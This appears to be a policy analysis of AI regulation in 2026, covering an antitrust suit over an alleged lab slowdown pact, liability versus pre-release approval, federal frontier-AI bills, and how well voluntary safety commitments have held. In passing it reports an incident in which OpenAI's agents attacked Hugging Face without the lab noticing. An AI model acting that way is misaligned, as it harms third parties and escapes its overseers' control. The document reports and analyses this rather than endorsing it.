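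Price-fixing cases usually rely on secret meetings, but these plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, described the main events they cite:

- **July:** Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which acknowledged the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Company representatives then began meeting regularly as a working group.
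- **12 September:** Amodei published his essay, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed with it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July.
- **14 September:** Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption.
- **15 September:** Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

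The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew their coordination might be illegal, and that going ahead without one shows intent. By this reasoning, a cautious company that asks whether its plan is legal creates evidence against itself. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' assurance that they don't mind companies asking for an exemption.

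They claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Subscribers pay partly for future improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers get less for the same price. A lab could owe large damages even if each customer lost little. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agreement makes a $20 monthly plan worth only $18. Each subscriber loses $24 a year, and ten million subscribers lose $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million.

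The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. Musk didn't promise anything in his post. Altman's specific commitment was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit how fast OpenAI improves its models. Praising a competitor's essay does not amount to accepting a contract. None of the statements that Levine and Stan describe sets a rate of progress or a date for slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic also released stronger models within about two weeks of the essay. The plaintiffs had no internal documents or confidential witnesses when they sued.

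Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work that had already begun. The statement proves little if the three companies discussed only tests and security, but the case becomes much stronger if they discussed how long to delay their next models. The plaintiffs could find out only if the judge lets the case continue to discovery, when the companies must hand over documents.

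Proving harm may be just as hard. The plaintiffs concede that an agreement made in September could not yet have affected finished products, because labs take months to develop models. To calculate damages, they would have to show how good the models would have become without the agreement, which nobody can observe. They argue that a court should stop the agreement now because it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models.

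According to Stan, the plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented their fears about AI. They don't need to, because under *Professional Engineers*, sincere concern about safety would not excuse an agreement to compete less. The lawsuit is therefore a poor test of whether Amodei is right about the danger.

When Levine updated his account on 3 October, the companies had received the complaint but had not responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. The judge had not allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers, and had scheduled the first conference for 23 December.

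### Lawful ways to coordinate

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued that labs have more room to work together on safety than one would think from the debate over a waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller wrote that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the routes lawyers have suggested suit safety standards better than limits on pace.

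| Route | Can it support common safety standards? | Can it support a shared limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting body | Yes | Only indirectly, through safety tests |
| Letter from the Justice Department or FTC | Yes | Possibly, if the limit is narrow |
| Joint petition to government | Labs can ask for them | Labs can ask for one, but not start it together |
| State law with official supervision | Yes | Probably, though its reach is uncertain |
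| Exemption by Congress | Yes | Yes, if the exemption covers pace |
| Federal rule for every lab | Yes | Yes, without any agreement |

One of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. It could agree on how to test models, secure their weights and report incidents. It could also recommend that labs not release a model until it passes a particular test, which would slow some of them down. But a lab that made its models safe quickly could still move ahead, so the labs would keep competing.

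A shared cap on the computing power used for capability research would be much harder to defend, because it would hold back every lab regardless of how safe its models were. Something like Amodei's fifth principle, which ties progress to safety, would therefore carry less antitrust risk than the caps that Dean and Larsen prefer, although a cap is easier to audit.

Companies can also abuse standards. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring kept plastic pipes out of an influential safety code by recruiting 230 people to join the organisation that wrote it and vote against allowing plastic. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. Startups and developers of open models would have similar reasons to worry about a body whose members were mostly the largest labs.

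A Justice Department business review letter offers more certainty. Companies describe a plan, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge that plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about cooperation against Covid-19 within seven days, so they can act quickly when they choose to. Labs could submit a draft agreement on a 90-day wait, specifying its scope and expiration date.

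Even with a favourable letter, private plaintiffs such as the customers in *Buist* could still sue, and the department can change its position. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts favoured such a letter but lacked confidence in today's agencies. An administration that accuses the labs of building barriers to competition also seems unlikely to approve a joint limit on progress.

Labs face little antitrust risk when they ask the government to restrict them. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways could campaign together for laws against the trucking industry, even if they wanted to harm it as a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory waiting period. But the ruling protects only the request, so if they began observing the wait together before Congress acted, Section 1 of the Sherman Act would apply.

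Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. Their argument relies on *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted how many raisins growers could sell. Later decisions added two conditions for private companies. The state must clearly intend to replace competition with regulation, and its officials must actively supervise what the companies do.

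This could protect a limit on pace as well as safety standards, since the raisin programme limited output. But California would need officials who could review the labs' decisions, not just approve whatever they proposed. It is also unclear whether one state could authorise an agreement that affected customers in other states. Congress could also override the state's law. Sacks would presumably dislike this route more than a federal waiver, because it would give California even more influence over AI.

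Congress could remove the legal risk by passing an exemption. It would have to decide whether the exemption covered only discussions or also limits on training and release, and whether it blocked private lawsuits. One of the Chamber's experts feared that new technology might make any rules Congress wrote obsolete. Joining an agreement would still be voluntary, so a lab that didn't want to slow down could refuse.

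One expert who opposed an exemption recommended regulating AI before it does harm, arguing that the developers had shown they wouldn't manage the risks themselves. If Congress made every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its research, as Amodei proposed in November, the labs would not need an agreement with one another. Sacks could still object that Anthropic had shaped the rule to suit itself. But his accusation that the labs want a cartel fits this proposal less well than it fits the waiver, because Congress rather than the labs would set the limit.

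## Liability after harm or government approval before release

Sacks opposed the approval regime that Amodei wanted when he told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 to slow down on their own. According to Constantin, Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already disciplined the labs, and told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede liability.

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. A person injured by a product can win damages by showing that it had a manufacturing defect, that the maker failed to warn of a danger, or that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. No official has to decide in advance how safe the product should be, so the maker can release it as soon as it is ready. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them whenever prevention costs less.

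OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident partly supports the idea that companies correct themselves. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, kept some of its largest runs on hold after that, and made it harder for models under test to reach the internet. But market pressure works through customers, and an AI accident can hurt people who never bought anything from the lab. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which could not have protected itself by switching to Claude.

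### The "DMV for AI" dispute

Sacks and Amodei had argued about approval a month earlier, after Gavin Baker appeared on Sacks's podcast. Baker repeated the alleged remark about Anthropic becoming the only private company in the world, and blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. He thought this dislike was increasing opposition to data centres and might make America lose its lead. He wanted Amodei to speak more positively about AI.

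Amodei replied in a post on X on 15 August. He denied that warnings from AI executives were the main cause of the hostility, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust". According to Ma, he thought people would dismiss an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer, and he saw the remedy as "actually curing cancer". He agreed that AI companies, including his own, had not yet kept their big promises.

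*分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands and distributing it to everyone. He argued that fair procedures tie power to rules instead of individuals. Formal courts can be rigid, he wrote, but they protect weak people far better than mob justice does. Amodei (2026) also wrote that he was "very supportive" of the pre-release testing the Trump administration was reportedly planning, though he wanted to see the details.

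Sacks answered on 17 August with nine points. He accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, saying that critics opposed rules that an industry uses to shield itself from competition, not all regulation. 高 reported that Sacks also said Anthropic had hired several former Biden administration officials and built a network of like-minded organisations to promote its preferred rules. Sacks called an agency that approved models "a DMV for AI" and predicted that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He wrote that these queues would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints.

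The label is slightly misleading, because a DMV licenses drivers and registers cars but doesn't approve the design of new ones. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and a federal regulator can order a recall of cars that don't. Amodei blurred the same distinction when he named cars, aircraft and medicines together as models for AI regulation, since only aircraft and medicines need government approval before sale. Treating AI like cars would impose binding standards without making developers wait for approval, though a recall would be useless for an open model that thousands of people had already copied.

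Kahn sided with Amodei. He repeated a quip by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI does, and noted that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He also pointed out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. The restaurant comparison is a good answer to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but a weaker one to Sacks's point about queues, because a restaurant doesn't lose a technological race by opening three months late.

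### Shavell's test

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed four criteria for choosing between making injurers pay after an accident and setting safety rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought that knowledge and running costs generally favoured liability, while the chance that injurers couldn't pay or wouldn't be sued favoured rules.

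Liability works well when a company knows more than a regulator about the dangers of its product and the cost of reducing them. The company then uses that knowledge to choose precautions, whereas a badly informed regulator may demand too much or too little. The labs know more about their models than federal officials do. But OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and a lab that misjudges a danger will also misjudge how much it might have to pay in damages.

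Ability to pay matters because a bankrupt company can't compensate anyone. If the harm could exceed everything the company owns, the company has no financial reason to worry about the excess.

To win a lawsuit, a victim must also identify who caused the harm and prove the connection. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital has to work out which model he used, then persuade a court that the developer should pay for what he did. Many American courts also refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes financial loss but no injury or property damage, and much of the harm from hacking is financial. In the worst outcomes Amodei describes, the courts might no longer be functioning.

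Liability is cheaper to run because courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect companies that would never have caused one. This is a strong argument against licensing every business that uses AI, but a much weaker one against licensing frontier labs, because there are so few of them. If a regulator reviewed 30 models a year at $10 million each (both figures are invented), the total would be $300 million, less than it costs to train some individual models.

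### A lab that declines a worthwhile safeguard

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab's models have a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would eliminate the risk, so society would want the lab to buy it.

If the lab can pay at most $50 billion, its expected liability is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion a year. The safeguard would cost twice what the lab could expect to save in damages, so the lab doesn't adopt it. The courts in this example work perfectly and the lab knows the exact risk, yet other people still bear $1.5 billion a year of expected harm. A rule requiring the safeguard would solve the problem.

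The result depends on how rich the lab is and how likely it is to lose in court:

| What the lab can pay | Chance it has to pay after an accident | Expected liability per year | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | $10 million | No |
| $50 billion | 100% | $500 million | No |
| $131 billion | 100% | $1.31 billion | Yes |
| $131 billion | 50% | $655 million | No |

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it published its prospectus, so Sacks's argument works better for the richest labs than the standard example suggests. A company that rich would buy the safeguard if courts always held it liable for the harm it caused. It might also be able to raise more money by selling shares, though investors would presumably pay much less for them after a disaster. But the lab would not buy the safeguard if its chance of having to pay fell below about 76%, and victims of a complicated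 AI accident could seldom be that confident of winning.

The table's first row shows a problem for both Sacks and Amodei, who want to spare small companies from regulation. A startup with $1 billion faces only $10 million a year in expected liability, so the threat of lawsuits restrains it least. Few small companies can train a dangerous model today, but more will be able to as training gets cheaper.

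Lawmakers could strengthen liability instead of replacing it by making labs buy insurance. Insurers would then charge careless labs more. American nuclear plants have to carry insurance and share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, though they also need a government licence. Insurers would struggle to price coverage for AI catastrophes because there haven't been any.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. This would suit the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage compared with what it revealed about OpenAI's control of its agents. But both remedies would need new law or new rulings, so they don't support Sacks's claim that liability *already*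 disciplines the labs.

In a second paper that year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits, because the threat of being sued gives the most dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

### What approval costs

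An approval regime can also do more harm than good. Suppose users would gain $4 billion a year from a new model, and a review delays it by three months, so they lose $1 billion. If the review cuts the chance of a $200 billion accident that year from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm, and society only breaks even. An equally effective one-month review would cost users about $333 million and be clearly worthwhile. Sacks is therefore right to care about queues, but they are as much a reason to set deadlines and hire enough staff as a reason to reject approval.

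Reviewers will also make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Nine dangerous models and 99 safe ones would fail, so only about one in twelve of the failed models would be dangerous. The government would also approve one dangerous model. Retesting the models that fail would clear most of the safe ones but lengthen the delay. Limiting reviews to the most capable models would also help, because dangerous models should be more common among them.

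Approval can favour established companies, which can wait longer and pay more lawyers. It can also let politicians reward friends and punish enemies, a risk Anthropic has faced. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model. The British government was worried enough to study the consequences of losing access to American models, Kahn reported in August. Fortune had run a headline on 16 June saying that the United States already had a licensing regime for frontier AI but "just doesn't want to admit it".

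Officials who can restrict a model informally may have more room for favouritism than officials bound by published tests, deadlines and appeals. The risk of political misuse is therefore a reason to write an approval law carefully, as well as a reason to avoid one. The administration Sacks advises was also already deciding who could use at least one frontier model, which weakens his warning about a future DMV.

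### Lawsuits and liability law in December 2026

Europe is about to test part of Sacks's preferred approach. As Constantin noted, from 9 December 2026 EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means victims don't have to prove the maker was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though a court can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

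Only individuals can claim under the European liability rules, and not for property they use purely for work, so a company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing. The EU also has its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. Europe therefore combines liability with regulation, as Shavell recommended, although Constantin presented it as having reached the same conclusion as Sacks.

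American states are suing OpenAI under existing law. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some people harm themselves. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

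These suits help Sacks's case because they are good evidence that AI companies already face legal pressure. State governments can also afford cases that a single family could not. But the complaints concern harm to the chatbot's users, which is easier to trace than harm from a cyberattack or an engineered virus. They don't show whether courts could deal with the dangers that led Amodei to call for government approval before release.

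Some members of Congress think victims need more help. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An earlier bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, would create a federal right to sue developers and require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States. That could help Americans sue a Chinese company like Moonshot, though collecting damages could still be difficult.

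Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, evidently saw no conflict between liability and approval. In September 2025 he co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, a liability bill, and in the same week he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

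### Whether approval would displace liability

Sacks's claim that approval would supersede product liability is plausible, because it has happened in other industries. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court stopped a patient from suing under state law over a burst heart catheter because federal regulators had approved the device before sale. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drugmaker, even though regulators had approved the drug's label. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

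Congress can therefore keep both liability and government approval by adding a sentence to the law. A draft that Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte produced in June would have preserved "product liability claims", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Sacks could ask for the same protection in any approval bill. His objection supports including that protection but doesn't count against approval itself.

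### The federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That was a rapid change from September, when a Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a provision to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

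| Proposal | Who would test models | How government could stop a model | Stronger state laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent organisations | It could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Would survive |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | Would survive |
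| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release or issue emergency orders | Would survive |
| Anthropic's leaked draft of October | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court | Mostly overridden |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Sacks means by a DMV, because it would require permission for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the version she and Obernolte introduced in July covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and used spending on AI development to identify the larger companies. The 10²⁶ cutoff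 is ten times the one Sacks objected to in November.

The SAFE AI Act combines approval with liability. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. A regulator would therefore oversee the lab, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer right to sue. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grew and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues thought would allow it to ban fully automated research.

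Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote the proposal with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy put more emphasis on clear rules and on leaving room for states like hers.

The draft's main weakness is timing. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. In September 2026, Amodei worried about what a swarm of agents might do within 6 to 12 months, so on his forecast the evaluators would start work too late. The liability rule might influence labs sooner if Congress let it take effect at once.

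### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October, was weaker than all three. Hashim (2026) criticised it in detail in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Outside evaluators would assess the labs but would not need a licence or have to meet any federal standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

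The draft also made it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case in federal court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

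Under Anthropic's proposal, government could block a model only if it risked causing more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. These thresholds seem more reasonable for deciding what a company must disclose than when government may act, because officials would have to predict a large disaster and then prove their prediction to a judge.

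The draft's most far-reaching provisions concerned state law. It would have overridden California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. It also lends some support to Sacks's fear of displacement, although the provision Hashim described covered orders to suspend models, not payments to victims.

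Some of the draft was better than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised the draft's requirements for company security and its treatment of escaped models and automated AI research. He explained the rest as Anthropic protecting itself after the administration had targeted it. The explanation is convincing because going through a court would protect a lab from a vindictive official, but it would protect a reckless lab equally well. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

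### Where Sacks and Amodei stand

Sacks mostly favors liability after harm. He wants lawsuits, customers and existing criminal law to discipline the labs, and a single federal rulebook to replace state AI laws. His October comments on Anthropic's bill suggest he may accept a few federal duties for the largest developers, but he still opposes making labs wait for permission before release.

Amodei comes close to supporting government approval before release, though only for frontier companies, and he has changed his mind about how government should block a model. His June plan would let government do so itself, Anthropic's October draft would have required it to go to court, and his five principles of November would again let it act itself. Of the three, the November principles are closest to the SAFE AI Act.

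Anthropic once argued for something like Sacks's position. In a July 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, it asked legislators to cut back the enforcement allowed before any harm had occurred and to rely more on holding developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. Amodei asks for more now because he thinks the dangers have become clear enough to test for. By Shavell's reasoning, better tests are a good reason to move from liability towards rules, because they make a regulator less dependent on what the company knows.

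## How well voluntary commitments have held

Sacks assumes that labs can restrain themselves if they want to, while Amodei assumes that they will not keep their promises when competition gets intense. Since 2023 the labs have made promises to two presidents, to foreign governments and to the public, so both assumptions can now be compared with the labs' record.

### The 2023 White House commitments

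In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They also promised to reward people who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease. None of the commitments required a company to slow down.

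In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company got a point for each yes, which had to be supported by something it had published by the end of 2024. Working separately, two researchers scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest.

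The average score was 53%. These are some of the individual scores:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Nvidia | 50.0% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, though many got full marks only because they made no models that generate either. The eight that did averaged 84%. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models could do, which is unsurprising because companies have a commercial reason to describe their products.

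The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one passage, but its individual scores can't average that much.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, a point that even OpenAI, the top scorer, missed.

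The scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did, so they suggest but don't prove that companies kept the promises that were easy to keep or good for business and neglected the others. A company may protect its model weights well but say little about it, because describing its security would help attackers. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

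The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments to begin with. Anthropic would probably have tested its models even if the White House hadn't asked. The study is weak evidence for either man's position, but it does show that well over a year after most of the companies had signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

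Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each kind of company, and verifiable by outsiders. OpenAI made a precise promise in July 2023 that outsiders couldn't verify. It said it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on learning to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Because outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI divided its chips, they learned that it had fallen short only after people left.

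### The Seoul commitments

The companies went further at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to state in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level. This was much closer to pacing than anything in the 2023 commitments, though each company chose its own limits.

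Four more companies signed the Seoul commitments later. By March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 signatories. xAI had published only a draft. It missed its own May deadline for a final version and published one in August. Google had a framework but was late with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that summer 60 British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

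These failures have more to do with lateness than safety, and most of the leading labs did publish something. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab is keeping the promise to stop. If a lab never announces that a model has crossed its limit, its models may all have been safe, or it may have set the limit very high.

A lab can also change the limits it sets for itself. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but the clause makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on its least careful competitor.

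In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, graded seven companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep extremely capable AI under control. The institute grades harshly and has strong views about AI, but the low grades for planning fit a problem with the Seoul promise. The labs had agreed to stop if the danger became intolerable, but they had not convincingly explained how they would know when it had.

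### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, each requiring stricter protections than the one below. If the company became able to build more dangerous models before it had the required protections, it would pause training or delay release until those protections were ready.

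Anthropic acted on part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4, it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, so it added the next level of protections without being sure they were necessary. But a few days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before having to meet it.

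In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the strictest protections in the second group. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety, and to match or exceed its competitors' efforts. It said it would consider delaying development if it was clearly leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

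Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors continued. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also thought that a company couldn't reach the highest levels of security without the government's help, and that Washington had turned against regulation since 2023.

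The reasoning is respectable and much the same as the case against going first. But the promise was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it even when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had plenty of rivals in 2023, so competition can hardly have surprised it. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, understood why Anthropic made the change but told *Time* that he worried about losing the fixed thresholds. Without them, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

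Anthropic's old promise might have mattered within the year. It had set stricter security requirements for when AI dramatically sped up AI research, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic said it had reached that point. Under the old policy, the company would have had to show that it met those requirements or stop. It might have met them, or it might have rewritten them, as it did in May 2025.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is the best evidence for Amodei's view that voluntary promises weaken under competition. It also embarrasses him, because he was in charge at the time. Sacks could correctly say that nobody forced Anthropic to do it. But he told the labs to agree not to build superintelligence, and Anthropic, the firm that talks most about the danger, had decided seven months earlier that it wouldn't promise to stop alone.

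Anthropic also kept a voluntary limit that month when it refused to lift its restrictions on military use, and Trump turned federal agencies against it. A company can evidently keep a promise under great pressure, but this pressure came from a customer, and Anthropic could refuse that customer without letting a rival build a better model.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

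Zuckerberg, who had publicly opposed calls for pacing in July, seems to have been the main author of the Trump AI accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cited an unnamed source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, noted that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing event but did not sign.

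The companies agreed to set up "four layers of controls and audits" for frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described them:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
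2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

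Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it set no deadlines, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* added that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The four layers also don't limit how fast a company may improve its models, so a lab could double its pace and still comply fully if its controls kept working.

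The accord is close to Sacks's position. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu thought Sacks regarded the matter as settled.

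Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He was warmer at the White House meeting, predicting that "we can win safely" if the companies worked with the president, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In November he likened the accord's steps to embedded evaluators, which slightly overstated the similarity. An auditor can satisfy the third layer by visiting occasionally and checking whether the company's own controls work, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators to have an employee's access and look at how the company trains its models.

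By the standards Wang and colleagues proposed, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. It covers a few companies in roughly the same business, so hardly any of them can comply by having nothing to label. But it is still vague about what counts as a robust control, and it doesn't require companies to publish anything that would let outsiders check their compliance.

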